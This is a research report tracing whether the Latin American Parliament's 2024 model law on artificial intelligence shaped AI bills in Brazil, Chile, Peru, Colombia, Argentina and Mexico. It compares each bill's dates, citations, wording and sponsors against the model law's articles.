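# The influence of Parlatino's model AI law on national AI bills in Latin America

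## What the model law says and how it could influence a national bill

The Latin American and Caribbean Parliament (Parlatino), founded in 1964 and based in Panama City, is an assembly of delegates from the region's national parliaments. It cannot make law for any country, but it adopts declarations and model laws. A model law is written like a statute but has no legal force, so national legislators may copy, adapt or ignore it. Parlatino has produced model laws on subjects from migration to neurotechnology, and its assembly approved one on artificial intelligence (AI) in December 2024. By then, several national parliaments, including Brazil's and Chile's, were already considering their own AI bills. This report examines whether the model law influenced those bills or later ones.

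Parliaments are not obliged to take up Parlatino's model AI law. Miguel Enrique Charbonet, the Cuban deputy who presented the AI text at each stage, told colleagues in December 2024 that Parlatino's model laws are not binding and that each parliament has to adapt them to its own conditions, according to the minutes of the commission on education, culture, science and technology (Parlatino, *XLI (41ª) Reunión de la Comisión de Educación, Cultura, Ciencia, Tecnología*, 2024). Article 1 of Parlatino's *Ley Modelo de Inteligencia Artificial para América Latina y el Caribe* offers legislators basic material for deciding how to legislate, and Articles 3 and 13 apply only if a country accepts the proposals. The model law sets no deadline for parliaments and has no reporting requirement, so a sponsor's use of the text would be visible only if the sponsor mentioned it or copied its words.

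There is also some reason to doubt that many legislators knew about the model law. At the assembly that approved it, Ana Olivera, president of Uruguay's lower house, said that Parlatino needed to make its work better known, even in its members' own parliaments, according to Parlatino's minutes.

### From a committee room to the assembly

The idea for the AI law grew out of an earlier Parlatino model law on neurorights, which are legal protections for the brain and its activity against misuse of technology. While working on that text, its drafters had come to see AI as one of the two main threats to mental privacy and integrity. On 29 June 2023, four commissions met jointly in Panama, where Luis Del Vasto, an official at Panama's authority for government innovation, lectured on the history of AI and the case for a legal and ethical framework. Ramiro Gutiérrez, an Argentine deputy, and the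 criminal lawyer Rodrigo Bentaberry warned that organised crime could acquire autonomous weapons. That September, during a world summit in Montevideo for parliamentary committees on the future, the education commission decided unanimously to draft a model law on AI.

Nine people drafted the model law. Two came from UNESCO's science office in Montevideo, and most of the others were academics or specialists. Only two of the nine, Charbonet and Rodrigo Goñi of Uruguay, sat in a national parliament. The model law's list of drafters includes no legislator from Brazil, Chile, Peru, Colombia, Argentina or Mexico.

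Charbonet presented the draft on 7 March 2024. Decisiones Panamá's *PARLATINO analiza borrador de ley modelo sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) reported that day that he wanted legal rules for the use of AI and ethical principles for its development. Delegates had until 30 April to study the text. The attendance list in Parlatino's *XL Reunión de la Comisión de Educación, Cultura, Ciencia, Tecnología y Comunicación* (2024) includes legislators from Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Mexico but none from Brazil or Peru, though some parliamentary staff followed online without giving their names.

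The model law had its widest audience so far at an interparliamentary conference on AI in Panama on 4 July 2024. Charbonet presented it in the morning to members of five commissions. The education commission's agenda for the afternoon included its approval, but the minutes, Parlatino's *Reunión Extraordinaria de la Comisión de Educación, Cultura, Ciencia, Tecnología y Comunicación* (2024), show no vote on the text as a whole. Members agreed to a request from the Chilean deputy Sara Concha to add the rights of children and adolescents to Article 5, and they kept the text open for comments until 1 September.

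Two Paraguayan deputies reported on the conference to their chamber. Liz Acosta's report of 5 August, filed with the Cámara de Diputados de Paraguay (2024), largely reproduces the commission's minutes, including the change to Article 5, and proposes no bill. A second deputy's report to the Cámara de Diputados de Paraguay, dated 16 July, devotes pages to a policy guide from CAF, the region's development bank, but includes little more about the model law than its title and the name of its presenter. A national parliament could therefore have the model law on file without any member having acted on it.

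Parlatino's assembly unanimously approved the model law on 5 December 2024, after Charbonet presented it. Parlatino's *Acta de la Reunion de Directiva de Comisiones* (2024) records that Charbonet had told a meeting of commission heads two days earlier that the text was finished. The same agenda item at the assembly also covered model laws on agroecology, parental responsibility and racism, and the assembly's minutes record no debate on the AI law. The minutes give the year as 2025, which must be a mistake, because the same session elected officers for 2024–2026 and the minutes give the day as Thursday, which 5 December was in 2024.

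The text on Parlatino's website may differ in places from the approved version. It cites a European document of 13 March 2024, so it is later than the draft that delegates discussed on 7 March, but its Article 5 lacks the addition on children that the commission accepted in July. Any comparison with a national bill has to allow for these possible differences.

### The 13 articles

An essay called the Conceptual Note precedes the articles and takes up more pages than they do. Article 2 makes it an inseparable part of the law. The note discusses what intelligence is, outlines the history of AI decade by decade, and tells the story of a robot that stood for election in a Tokyo district in 2018. It also reproduces UNESCO's ethical principles and the 23 that researchers drew up at a 2017 conference in Asilomar, California. Its definition of AI comes from a Chilean senator's presentation.

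Much of the Note would be hard for a court to apply, but it includes material that the articles leave out. When a senator from Aruba asked in March 2024 how the model law dealt with weapons, Charbonet answered that it covered military uses of AI. No article in the published text mentions weapons. The subject comes up in the drafting history and in the Asilomar list, which opposes an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.

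Article 5, on principles and fundamental rights, is the core of the model law. Most of it reproduces a declaration on human rights in digital environments that the University of Deusto, in Bilbao, issued in November 2018. The article takes sixteen rights from the declaration, most of which concern the internet more than AI, such as the rights to be forgotten by search engines, to disconnect, to decide what happens to one's accounts after death, and to equal treatment of one's network traffic. Two deal directly with automated decisions. They give a person the right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision based on an algorithm, and the right to have a human review any automated decision that affects rights and freedoms.

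The drafters then added four rights of their own: full redress for AI harm that the victim did not cause, access to mediation or arbitration in which a human makes the decision, respect for a gender perspective, and protection against algorithmic bias. Article 5 ends by recommending that national laws also guarantee neurorights.

Article 6 lets each country choose its competent authority, the public body that would apply the law. Article 7 gives that body a long list of functions, some suited to a regulator and others to an education ministry. The authority would issue general regulations, judge infringements, include AI in national development plans and run public awareness campaigns. It would also promote the teaching of AI in schools and hospitals and the anonymisation of databases.

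The remaining articles are short. Article 8 makes the rules general and binding throughout the country. Article 9 gives everyone a fast legal action against public authorities or private parties who violate or threaten their rights. Article 10 provides for full reparation of damage caused by AI applied without consent or with poor information. Articles 11 to 13 cover adaptation to national law, procedure for sanctions, and entry into force.

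### What the model law leaves out

Many recent AI laws and bills use a different design, risk-based regulation, which sorts AI systems into classes by the harm they could do, bans the worst and puts heavier duties on the riskier ones. The best-known example is the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689). According to Argentina's Biblioteca del Congreso de la Nación (2025), the Act starts from the concern that opaque, complex and partly autonomous systems could damage fundamental rights.

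Examples from a single workplace show how the classes work. The Act the EU adopted in 2024 forbids employers from using AI to infer employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Software that filters job applications counts as high-risk, so its maker must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and design it so that a person can oversee it. A chatbot that answers applicants' questions must be clearly identified as a machine. Almost no duties apply to an office spam filter. Fines for the forbidden uses can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

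Under the model law, an applicant rejected by the software could ask for the logic of the decision and a human review, which is real protection. But its 13 articles have no risk classes to separate the filtering software from the chatbot, and they ban no uses, so they would not forbid the emotion detector. They also set no special duties for high-risk systems and don't tell the maker what to do before selling any of these products. Articles 7 and 12 mention sanctions, but the law defines no offences and sets no penalties.

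The drafters knew the European approach. The Conceptual Note recommends reading the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act, and a footnote to Article 7.16 says that the drafters adapted that paragraph from the text the European Parliament adopted in March 2024. Under the paragraph, authorities should encourage codes of conduct that protect vulnerable people, people with disabilities and gender equality. It closely matches Article 95 of the Act, which concerns codes that companies follow voluntarily rather than the Act's bans or high-risk duties.

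The drafters may have stopped there because, according to Article 2, AI changes so quickly that the law should leave wide room for new developments, as long as these respect the ethical foundations in the Conceptual Note. Alfredo Jiménez Barros, Parlatino's technical coordinator and one of the drafters, similarly told the commission in December 2024 that its recent model laws dealt with technologies whose uses nobody could yet foresee, so the drafters had relied on ethics to cover whatever came next. According to Parlatino's minutes, the Uruguayan senator Sebastián Sabini mentioned at the same meeting the view that ethics is hard to legislate on. This objection is strong here because a company cannot easily tell from a list of values whether its product is lawful.

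Parlatino did use the language of risk in other texts. In Parlatino's *Declaración*, the statement from the July 2024 conference, the legislators called for risk assessment in the design of AI systems and for rules that could prevent, detect or suspend systems with unacceptable dangers, but they did not say which dangers those were. In October 2024 Parlatino's president asked the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world body of national parliaments, for a risk-based approach to the international governance of AI (González Patricio (2024), in *Palabras del Presidente del PARLATINO, Diputado Rolando González Patricio*). A national legislator could have picked up the general idea of risk from either text, but neither these texts nor the model law offers a set of risk classes to copy, so any risk tiers in a national bill must come from another source.

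### Four tests of influence

Four kinds of evidence can show whether a national bill drew on the model law: dates, citations, wording and people.

A bill's date can rule out influence from the model law. The commission decided to write it in September 2023, and only the drafters had the text until March 2024, when delegates received a draft. An approved text has existed since December 2024. A bill written before these dates may still have changed later, so its amendments and committee reports need to be dated separately. Later timing makes influence possible but does not show that it happened.

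The strongest evidence that the model law influenced a national bill is a citation. It is most likely to appear in the explanatory memorandum, which gives the reasons for a bill and is where sponsors usually name the foreign and international texts they relied on. Committee reports and floor debates may also contain one. The citation has to be to this model law, because Parlatino has many others and a sponsor might mention the organisation for an unrelated reason. Bodies other than national parliaments may also cite the model law, as Parlasur, the parliament of the Mercosur trade bloc, did in a 2026 recommendation.

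Copied wording could show that a bill drew on the model law even if its sponsor did not say so, but this influence is hard to trace because so much of the model law's own wording comes from other texts. A bill's right to a "digital legacy" may come from the Deusto declaration rather than the model law. Parts of Article 7 come from Parlatino's earlier model laws on science and on neurorights. Article 9 follows, almost phrase for phrase, the clause in Argentina's constitution on *amparo*, the fast court action to protect basic rights, so the same words in an Argentine bill would be very weak evidence of influence. Passages for which the drafters credit no source are better evidence. These include Article 10's reparation for the "non-consented or ill-informed" application of AI and the right to mediation with a human decision-maker.

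If a delegate who discussed the draft in Panama later sponsored a national bill, the draft could have influenced that bill, since the delegate knew the text. But legislators also had other places to exchange ideas. Three weeks before the July conference, 30 parliamentarians from eight Latin American countries met in Buenos Aires to work on a common regional position on AI, according to *Cumbre Regional de Parlamentarios* (2024), a summary by the Internet Governance Forum (IGF). The IGF organised the meeting with Argentina's chamber of deputies. Someone who attended both meetings could have brought an idea home from either.

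The hardest problem for all these comparisons is that the model law and a national bill may share a source. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its 193 member states approved in 2021, sets out principles such as proportionality, human oversight, transparency and accountability. The model law copies the list into its Conceptual Note and relies on it in Article 5. A national drafter can take the same list directly from UNESCO and produce a bill that resembles the model law without ever having heard of Parlatino. The resemblance is evidence of the model law's influence only where both texts depart from UNESCO's in the same way, for instance by adding the same unusual right.

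According to GRULAC (2025), the Latin American and Caribbean group in the Inter-Parliamentary Union, Chile's bill drew on a comparative study that covered both the UNESCO recommendation and the EU model, and Brazil's is in line with the EU AI Act. Article 5 of the model law relies on the European ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which an expert group wrote in 2019, and Spain's Congreso de los Diputados counts the same group's work among the steps that led to the EU AI Act. A bill that follows the Act may therefore share ideas about human oversight or transparency with the model law without having taken them from it.

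## Brazil and Chile: two bills with risk categories

Brazil's Senate and Chile's Chamber of Deputies have each passed a broad AI bill that sorts systems by risk. The risk classes cannot have come from the model law, but other parts of the bills could have. Brazil's bill is easier to assess because it already existed when Parlatino decided to write a model law. Chile's government prepared its bill during the same months that Parlatino was drafting the model law, so the dates are much weaker evidence of whether the model law influenced it.

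### Brazil: a bill older than the model law

PL 2338/2023 (PL is short for *projeto de lei*, a bill) began as a draft by a commission of jurists, and Senator Rodrigo Pacheco filed it in May 2023. By 16 August the Senate's presidency had ordered that it be considered jointly with related bills, according to the official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). Parlatino's education commission made its decision in the last week of September. The jurists and Pacheco could not have used the model law, because nobody had started writing it when the bill was filed.

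The Senate did change the bill before passing it. Correio Braziliense (2025) reported that the final text included parts of seven other bills, as well as amendments from senators. The committee's minutes (Senado Federal, 2024) list seven bills that the new text made redundant, four of them from 2019 to 2021. According to a committee report by the Senado Federal, one of the two latest bills, both from 2024, set out principles for the use of AI, and the other dealt with AI as an aid to doctors, lawyers and judges. The Senate's presidency issued another order for joint consideration on 21 February 2024, two weeks before Parlatino's delegates received a draft of the model law, so these two bills probably also came too early to draw on it.

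The bill's structure is quite unlike the model law's. FIEMG's *Privacidade em Pauta* (2025), a guide from the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, has chapters on rights, risk classes and the governance of AI systems, in that order. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative Table*, which covers AI bills in six Latin American countries, gives more detail. A preliminary assessment determines a system's class. "Excessive risk" corresponds to the EU's class of unacceptable uses, and high-risk systems need an algorithmic impact assessment, a study of the harm they could do. People get the right to information, an explanation and the correction of unlawful discrimination, and the right to challenge a decision and have a human review it. The bill also creates a national system for AI regulation and governance, the SIA, which the data protection authority coordinates. The choice of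 that authority could not have come from the model law, because Article 6 leaves it to each country.

Brazil's senators could have borrowed from the model law at a later stage. They proposed almost 200 amendments, and the full Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). Parlatino's assembly had adopted the model law five days earlier, and delegates had first seen it nine months before the Senate vote. A committee report was on the agenda for 18 June (Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024)), when senators could have known the draft but not the final text.

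It is not yet known whether any of those amendments or committee reports mentions Parlatino. There is little reason to expect it, since no Brazilian legislators were among the model law's drafters or first audience. A citation would show that some senator knew the text, but it could hardly explain the risk classes or the main individual rights, which were already in Pacheco's bill.

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025. A special committee of the Chamber held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). It also held a seminar in Fortaleza on 24 November, which two of the Chamber's legislative consultants summarised in *Informação Técnica* (Carneiro and Fernandes, 2025). The Chamber had not passed the bill by late May 2026, when it was expected back on the agenda alongside a separate bill from the executive to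 create the SIA, according to Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026). Unlike the jurists, the deputies have had an approved model law available throughout their work.

### Chile: two drafts in the same months

President Gabriel Boric's government filed Chile's AI bill on 7 May 2024 (Poder Judicial, *Informe de proyecto de ley que "Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial"*, 2024). Parlatino's delegates, including Chileans, had received the draft model law exactly two months earlier.

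Chilean officials could therefore have seen Parlatino's draft. But the executive wrote this bill, and Parlatino's delegates are legislators, so within two months someone would have had to pass the draft to a ministry and the ministry would have had to use it.

The presidential message that opens the bill, Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (2024), serves as its explanatory memorandum and lists the government's sources. It begins with UNESCO's recommendation and an exercise in which more than 300 people assessed how ready Chile was to apply it. It then credits Chile's updated national AI policy, a December 2023 circular on AI in public offices, a Senate working group of more than 120 professionals, and a year of work in the Chamber of Deputies on an earlier AI bill. It also names the EU AI Act, voluntary commitments by American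 companies, Chinese rules on algorithms, a United Nations white paper, and the definition of AI that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) updated in 2023.

The list does not include Parlatino, and the terms "Parlatino", "Parlamento Latinoamericano" and "ley modelo" do not appear anywhere in the 52 pages of the message and the bill.

The lack of a citation does not fully exclude influence, because a government might not cite an unfinished draft even if its officials had read it. But the government was still adding international texts shortly before it filed the bill. The United Nations paper came out in April 2024, after Parlatino's delegates had received their draft. In July, the science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, listed much the same foreign models in slides published by ICARE (2024), a Chilean business association: the EU, the United States, China, the United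 Nations and the OECD.

The bill draws mainly on the European law. The message describes their risk-based approaches as similar, and the four risk classes are nearly the same: unacceptable, high, limited and "no evident risk". Article 6 bans seven kinds of system, including social scoring, the untargeted collection of facial images and software that infers emotions at work or school. Article 8 sets seven duties for high-risk systems, from risk management to cybersecurity. The data protection agency would enforce the law with fines of up to 20,000 monthly tax units, about US$1.4 million at the rates of December 2026.

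Even where Chile's bill and the model law address the same topic, their wording suggests different sources. Article 4 of the bill lists eight principles. The first seven match, in the same order, the seven requirements in the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI, and the eighth adds consumer protection. The model law uses UNESCO's list of ten principles, which starts with proportionality.

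Articles 20 and 21 provide for regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new systems before they go on sale. The model law has no similar provision. In a sandbox, a public body and a company agree on a plan for a limited period. A company that follows the plan in good faith is exempt from administrative fines but must still pay for any harm to third parties.

Congress merged the government's bill with the deputies' earlier one (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara (2025), *Ley de inteligencia artificial*, title page). The sponsors of the earlier bill also used the European regulation as their base, according to their statement of reasons (Cámara de Diputadas y Diputados, 2024). They wrote that the regulation was adopted in 2021, but it was only a proposal that year. The Chamber approved the merged text and sent it to the Senate (CADE, *Chile's Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances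 to the Senate*).

In Chile, the new government treated the bill's European design as a reason to rewrite it. Boric's successor, José Antonio Kast, appointed Ximena Lincolao as science minister. In August 2026 she called the bill incongruous and objected to its basis in European rules on risk prevention and prohibitions. Her replacement bill would look to the United States and Singapore, according to Ex-Ante's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). Corvalán's *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* (2026) reports experts' warnings that the government would have to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected. By October the plan was to drop the risk categories (Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026)).

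The Senate's committee on future challenges waited for a government amendment that did not come. In November it unanimously approved the existing bill in principle and set a provisional deadline of 4 December for changes, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* (2026). The government filed its substitute text that day. It would let people develop and use AI without prior authorisation and would leave penalties to other laws (Olmos and Rivera, 2026, *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA*).

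If Congress accepts the substitute, Chile's law could become more like Parlatino's, with no risk classes and no penalties of its own, but this similarity would be poor evidence of influence. Parlatino's assembly had already approved a law without risk categories when Lincolao wanted one, yet the models she named were American and Singaporean. Stronger evidence would be a citation of the model law in the substitute, or wording found only in the model law.

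### Human review of automated decisions

All three texts provide for some human check on AI, so comparing these provisions is a good way to look for borrowing. The texts differ in what they require and who must comply.

| Text | What it provides | Who has to act | How it is enforced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model law, Article 5 | A person's right to human review of any automated decision that affects rights and freedoms | Not specified | A fast court action under Article 9; no set penalty |
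| Brazil, PL 2338/2023 | A person's right to human review, with rights to an explanation and to challenge the decision | The companies and public bodies behind the system | A national system under the data protection authority |
| Chile, 2024 bill, Article 8 | High-risk systems that trained people can supervise | Providers and other operators | Fines of up to 10,000 monthly tax units, about US$700,000 |

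Article 5 of the model law does not specify whether the employer, the software company or a public office would have to provide the human reviewer when screening software rejects a job applicant. Under Brazil's bill, the applicant could also demand an explanation and contest the result.

Chile's bill would give the applicant no right to human review. The software's maker would have to design it so that trained staff could oversee it only if a government regulation listed such software as high-risk. The applicant could complain to the data protection agency or sue for damages. The Future of Privacy Forum lists human review among the rights in Brazil's bill but finds no explicit AI-related rights in Chile's.

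The substantive similarity is between the model law and Brazil's bill, and it can be explained without Parlatino's influence. When the University of Deusto issued the 2018 declaration that Parlatino copied, the EU's data protection regulation already gave people a right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions. Brazil's own data protection law, also from 2018, lets people request a review of such decisions, though it does not require a human reviewer. Brazilian jurists could draw on both laws before Parlatino took up the subject.

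Chile's human oversight provision is a rule about how systems are designed, and its wording is close to Article 14 of the EU AI Act. Both provisions aim to prevent or minimise the risks that arise when people use a high-risk system as intended or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. The model law's right to review doesn't include this wording about risks, and it applies to decisions already made.

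### From Chile to Parlatino

Chile's bill does not explicitly cite Parlatino's model law, and there is better evidence that Chile influenced the model law than the reverse. On 10 December 2021 Guido Girardi, who then chaired the Chilean Senate's committee on future challenges, spoke at a Parlatino seminar on neurotechnology, AI and digital platforms. In the model law, Parlatino cites his presentation as the source of its definition of AI: a machine's ability to show human capacities such as reasoning, learning, creativity and planning.

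Parlatino had already used Girardi's definition in its model law on neurorights, which was drafted with support from Chile's parliament and its technical staff. Article 7 of the model AI law borrows from the neurorights law, so Chilean work reached the AI law by two routes. Some of that work was originally European, since the definition's list of types of AI, from virtual assistants to drones, is credited to the European Commission.

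Sara Concha's request in July 2024 to add children's rights to Article 5 may be another example. Two months earlier, Boric's government had filed a bill that bans systems harmful to a person's honour, integrity or sexual development, and the ban specifically mentions children. The timing is consistent with the Chilean bill having influenced her request, but concern for children is too common for the dates alone to prove it.

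The committee Girardi had chaired also organised the Senate working group that the government credited in its 2024 message. Chile's bill and the model law therefore share a Chilean source, and readers could easily mistake similarities between them for borrowing from Parlatino. However, the two define AI differently. Chile's government used the OECD's wording instead of Girardi's, describing AI as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

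## Peru, Colombia, Argentina, Mexico and smaller countries

### Peru: risk rules that began in a 2023 law

Peru published Law 31814, which promotes AI for economic and social development, on 5 July 2023, nearly three months before Parlatino decided to write a model law. The Peruvian law therefore cannot have drawn on the model law.

Peru issued the regulations for its 2023 AI law in September 2025, as Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM. This was nine months after Parlatino's assembly approved the model law, so the regulations could have drawn on it. They ban some uses of AI and put extra duties on high-risk ones, such as software that selects job applicants. These rules must come from somewhere other than the model law. They come partly from the 2023 law, whose principles already include risk-based security standards. The split between banned and high-risk uses also resembles the one in the EU AI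 Act.

The decree's explanatory memorandum could still cite Parlatino on a different point, such as ethics or human oversight, but there is little reason to expect it. The executive wrote the decree, and no Peruvian legislator helped draft the model law or appears on the attendance list for March 2024.

### Colombia: a long list of sources without Parlatino

Colombia's government bill is a better test of the model law's influence. *Por medio del cual se regula la inteligencia artificial en Colombia* (Olaya Requene and Molina Gómez, 2025) discusses foreign examples at length, and it reached the Senate in July 2025, seven months after the model law became available. Its sponsors were the ministers of science and of information technology, and their covering letter is dated 7 May.

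The Colombian ministers' memorandum surveys the work of the OECD, UNESCO and the EU, then the laws and bills of twelve foreign countries, nine of them Latin American. A later chapter names four international references: the EU AI Act, Chile's 2024 bill, the OECD's principles and UNESCO's guidelines. Neither the memorandum nor the bill's 37 articles mention Parlatino, which had wanted its own text to serve as a regional reference. The ministers instead called Chile's bill a key reference for Latin America because it adapts the European approach to the region.

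The ministers' staff may have missed the model law. Several footnotes show that they consulted their web sources in July 2024, when Parlatino had only a draft. They updated the survey later, since it includes a Colombian copyright bill from October 2024 and the ministers' bill refers to a national AI policy from 2025. But the survey is careless. It describes an Argentine AI bill, 2505-D-2023, as a scheme of tax breaks for the software industry, gets the number of Brazil's bill wrong and presents Peru's law as a bill. The model law's absence from the survey is therefore weak evidence that anyone considered Parlatino's text and rejected it.

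Article 3 of the bill sets out twelve principles. Some match the model law's Conceptual Note almost exactly, including "prosperity of the environment and ecosystems" and a principle of proportionality and harmlessness. Both phrases come from UNESCO, which the ministers cite directly. Other principles, such as "human intervention and oversight" and "social and environmental well-being", follow the European list that Chile's bill also uses. The article has two principles on diversity and two on the environment, so the drafters seem to have combined the two lists without removing the overlaps.

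The last sentence of the Colombian bill's definition of AI, on computer systems, data and algorithms, repeats a 2019 Colombian government policy document that the ministers quote in their memorandum. The bill does not contain the additions that Parlatino's drafters made themselves, such as mediation with a human decision-maker.

The bill has four risk classes: prohibited, high, limited and low. It bans systems that people cannot control or shut down, systems meant to control a person's will, and systems that discriminate against or repress people. The science ministry would be the competent authority, while the existing regulator for consumers, competition and personal data would keep its powers. Private companies could face fines of up to 3,000 monthly minimum wages, a suspension of up to two years or permanent closure of the operation.

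The Colombian bill also treats human review differently from the model law. Under the bill, an automated lending decision counts as high-risk if there is no effective possibility of human review, so a bank could take its system out of that category by adding a reviewer. The model law gives borrowers a right to human review whatever the system's risk class.

At least 24 members of Congress are listed as co-sponsors. Colombian legislators attended Parlatino's March 2024 session, so a co-sponsor could have known the draft, but there is no sign of this in the memorandum. Bills that legislators wrote themselves after that session are more likely to cite it. The ministers list two general AI bills of this kind, 005/2024 and 154/2024, which deputies filed in July and August 2024.

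Colombian AI bills often fail before a vote. The ministers count four bills from 2020 to 2023 that sponsors withdrew or Congress shelved. The ministers' own bill needed to pass its first debate by 20 June 2026 to carry over into the next legislative year.

### Argentina: copying from Brussels, UNESCO and each other

An Argentine bill can be older than its date because sponsors often refile bills that have expired. Bills expire if the chamber where they start does not pass them in the year of filing or the next. Senator Juan Carlos Romero's bill on the control of AI systems, S-0071/2025, was filed three months after Parlatino's assembly, but in it he asked the Senate to refile an earlier bill, S-1747/23 (Romero, 2025). The lawyer Horacio Granero's list of Senate bills dates the earlier bill to 14 August 2023, before Parlatino decided to write a model law (Granero, 2024).

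Deputy Victoria Morales Gorleri's bill, 2505-D-2023, is the one that Colombia's ministers mistook for a software scheme. It is too early to have drawn on the model law, because nobody outside the drafting team had any text in 2023. Her memorandum, in the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina's *Marco legal para la regulación del desarrollo y uso*, tells the history of AI decade by decade from the 1950s, as Parlatino's Conceptual Note does. This might have looked like borrowing if the bill had come two years later, but the details differ. Morales Gorleri mentions Alan Turing, the 1956 Dartmouth conference and the early chatbot ELIZA, none of which is in Parlatino's chronology.

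Diego Giuliano and eight other deputies introduced a later bill, 6156-D-2024, after Parlatino had circulated its draft and Argentine legislators had attended the March session. The bill's text is in the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina's *Marco Regulatoria de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2024).

| | 2505-D-2023 (Morales Gorleri) | 6156-D-2024 (Giuliano and others) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk classes | Unacceptable, elevated, limited, insignificant | High, medium, low, plus a separate list of bans |
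| Bans | Broad grounds, such as unfair discrimination or undue influence on elections | Eight specific uses, such as social scoring |
| Enforcement | A new AI supervisory authority | An authority that the executive would choose |
| Harm | Compulsory liability insurance for developers, providers and users | No liability rules |
| Foreign and international texts named | None | EU AI Act, UNESCO's recommendation, and bills in Brazil, Chile and Mexico |

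Giuliano and the co-sponsors argued that a law based on the EU's would put Argentina at the forefront of regulation in Latin America. They did not mention Parlatino.

Their eight bans are the same as those in the EU AI Act, but the wording closely follows an online summary of the Act by the Future of Life Institute, which suggests that the summary was the direct source. The institute is the non-profit that organised the Asilomar conference. The ban on live facial recognition keeps the English abbreviation "RBI", for remote biometric identification, and its list of serious crimes ends with "etc.", which is unusual in a statute.

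The Argentine bill's medium-risk class also comes from the EU Act. The Act exempts some systems from its high-risk rules, for example if they only improve finished human work or do a preparatory task. The bill turns these exemptions into a separate class.

The adaptation applies the duties to explain results and handle complaints only to low-risk systems. Hiring software would be high-risk, so the authority would have to assess it before it went on sale. Read literally, though, the bill gives a rejected job applicant less protection than Article 5 of the model law does. The sponsors could have filled this gap from Parlatino's text if they had been using it.

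Argentine deputies have copied from one another. Giuliano's bill defines AI as the simulation of human intelligence by machines, which requires specialised hardware or software and focuses on reasoning, creativity, learning and self-correction. Bill 4079-D-2024 has almost exactly the same definition (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina, 2024). The model law uses Guido Girardi's definition instead.

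Argentina's bill 2130-D-2025, a framework bill filed after the model law was approved, gives the clearest evidence of a different source. The first three objectives in the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina's *Marco Normativo y de Desarrollo de los Sistemas de IA* (2025) are to provide a framework of values, principles and actions to guide public bodies; to guide people, groups, communities, institutions and the private sector; and to protect human rights and dignity. UNESCO's recommendation opens its own objectives with the same three points, in the same order and in very similar words. The model law copies UNESCO's values and principles but not these objectives, so the bill's sponsors must have found them elsewhere.

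Ramiro Gutiérrez has the best-documented link to the model law of any Argentine deputy, but the link is loose. Gutiérrez chaired Parlatino's commission on citizen security and spoke at the June 2023 meeting that preceded the decision to write the law. According to Parlatino, the talk was mainly about firearms. Gutiérrez and Rodrigo Bentaberry wanted to update Parlatino's framework law on guns and two international treaties to cover weapons that use AI.

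Gutiérrez did not sign the bills by Romero, Morales Gorleri or Giuliano, and a search found no AI bill under the deputy's name. Gutiérrez may still have co-signed another, because Argentine bills can have many signatories. A bill on autonomous weapons or organised crime would fit the deputy's interests better than a general AI law, but it would draw little from the model law, whose articles do not mention weapons.

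Other bills, including the Senate's S-2573/2024, remain to be compared with Parlatino's text. *En Argentina ¿se busca regular la IA?* (Glasserman Apicella, 2025) is a good place to continue. It collects complete bills up to January 2025 and comments on their strengths and risks.

Argentine deputies were still filing new proposals in 2026. One of them, *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial, Transparencia Algorítmica y Protección de Datos Personales* (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina, 2026), covers only the national public sector. Giuliano's bill was due to expire at the end of February 2026 unless the chamber passed it. An undated version of the same text, *Marco Regulatoria de la Inteligencia Artificial* (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina), has only Giuliano's signature and does not cite Parlatino either.

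### Mexico: many initiatives and one well-placed senator

Mexican legislators have filed dozens of AI initiatives, from criminal penalties for deepfakes to constitutional amendments that would let Congress pass a general AI law.

An early Mexican bill, from the spring of 2023, proposed a law on the ethical regulation of AI and robotics. According to Olaya Requene and Molina Gómez, an autonomous ethics council would oversee compliance and report every year, and official Mexican standards would turn ethical principles into rules. The bill's emphasis on ethics makes it closer in spirit to the model law than the European-style bills are, but its sponsor filed it months before Parlatino began work on the model law.

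Senator Ricardo Monreal proposed a federal AI law for Mexico on 2 April 2024, less than four weeks after Parlatino's delegates received their draft. His bill sorts systems by risk, and Giuliano's memorandum lists Mexico among the countries whose bills reflect the EU Act. The short interval and the risk classes make Parlatino's draft an unlikely source for the bill's main design.

Senator Ricardo Velázquez Meza was well placed to promote the model law in Mexico. He was Parlatino's secretary of commissions and took part in the March 2024 meetings, according to Decisiones Panamá. But he had less than six months to use the draft before the Senate's term ended on 31 August 2024, when the text was still open for comments.

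No Mexican initiative is known to cite the model law. This is weak evidence that none does, because there are many initiatives and their explanatory memoranda have not been searched. A search could start with initiatives filed after March 2024 by legislators who sat in Parlatino.

### Uruguay, Panama and Costa Rica

The model law's most direct route to a national parliament was through Rodrigo Goñi Reyes, who led the Uruguayan parliament's committee on the future. The recorded help, however, went from Uruguay to Parlatino. Goñi helped draft the model law, and Parlatino credits Uruguay's parliament and its technical staff with supporting plans for an Office of the Future at Parlatino.

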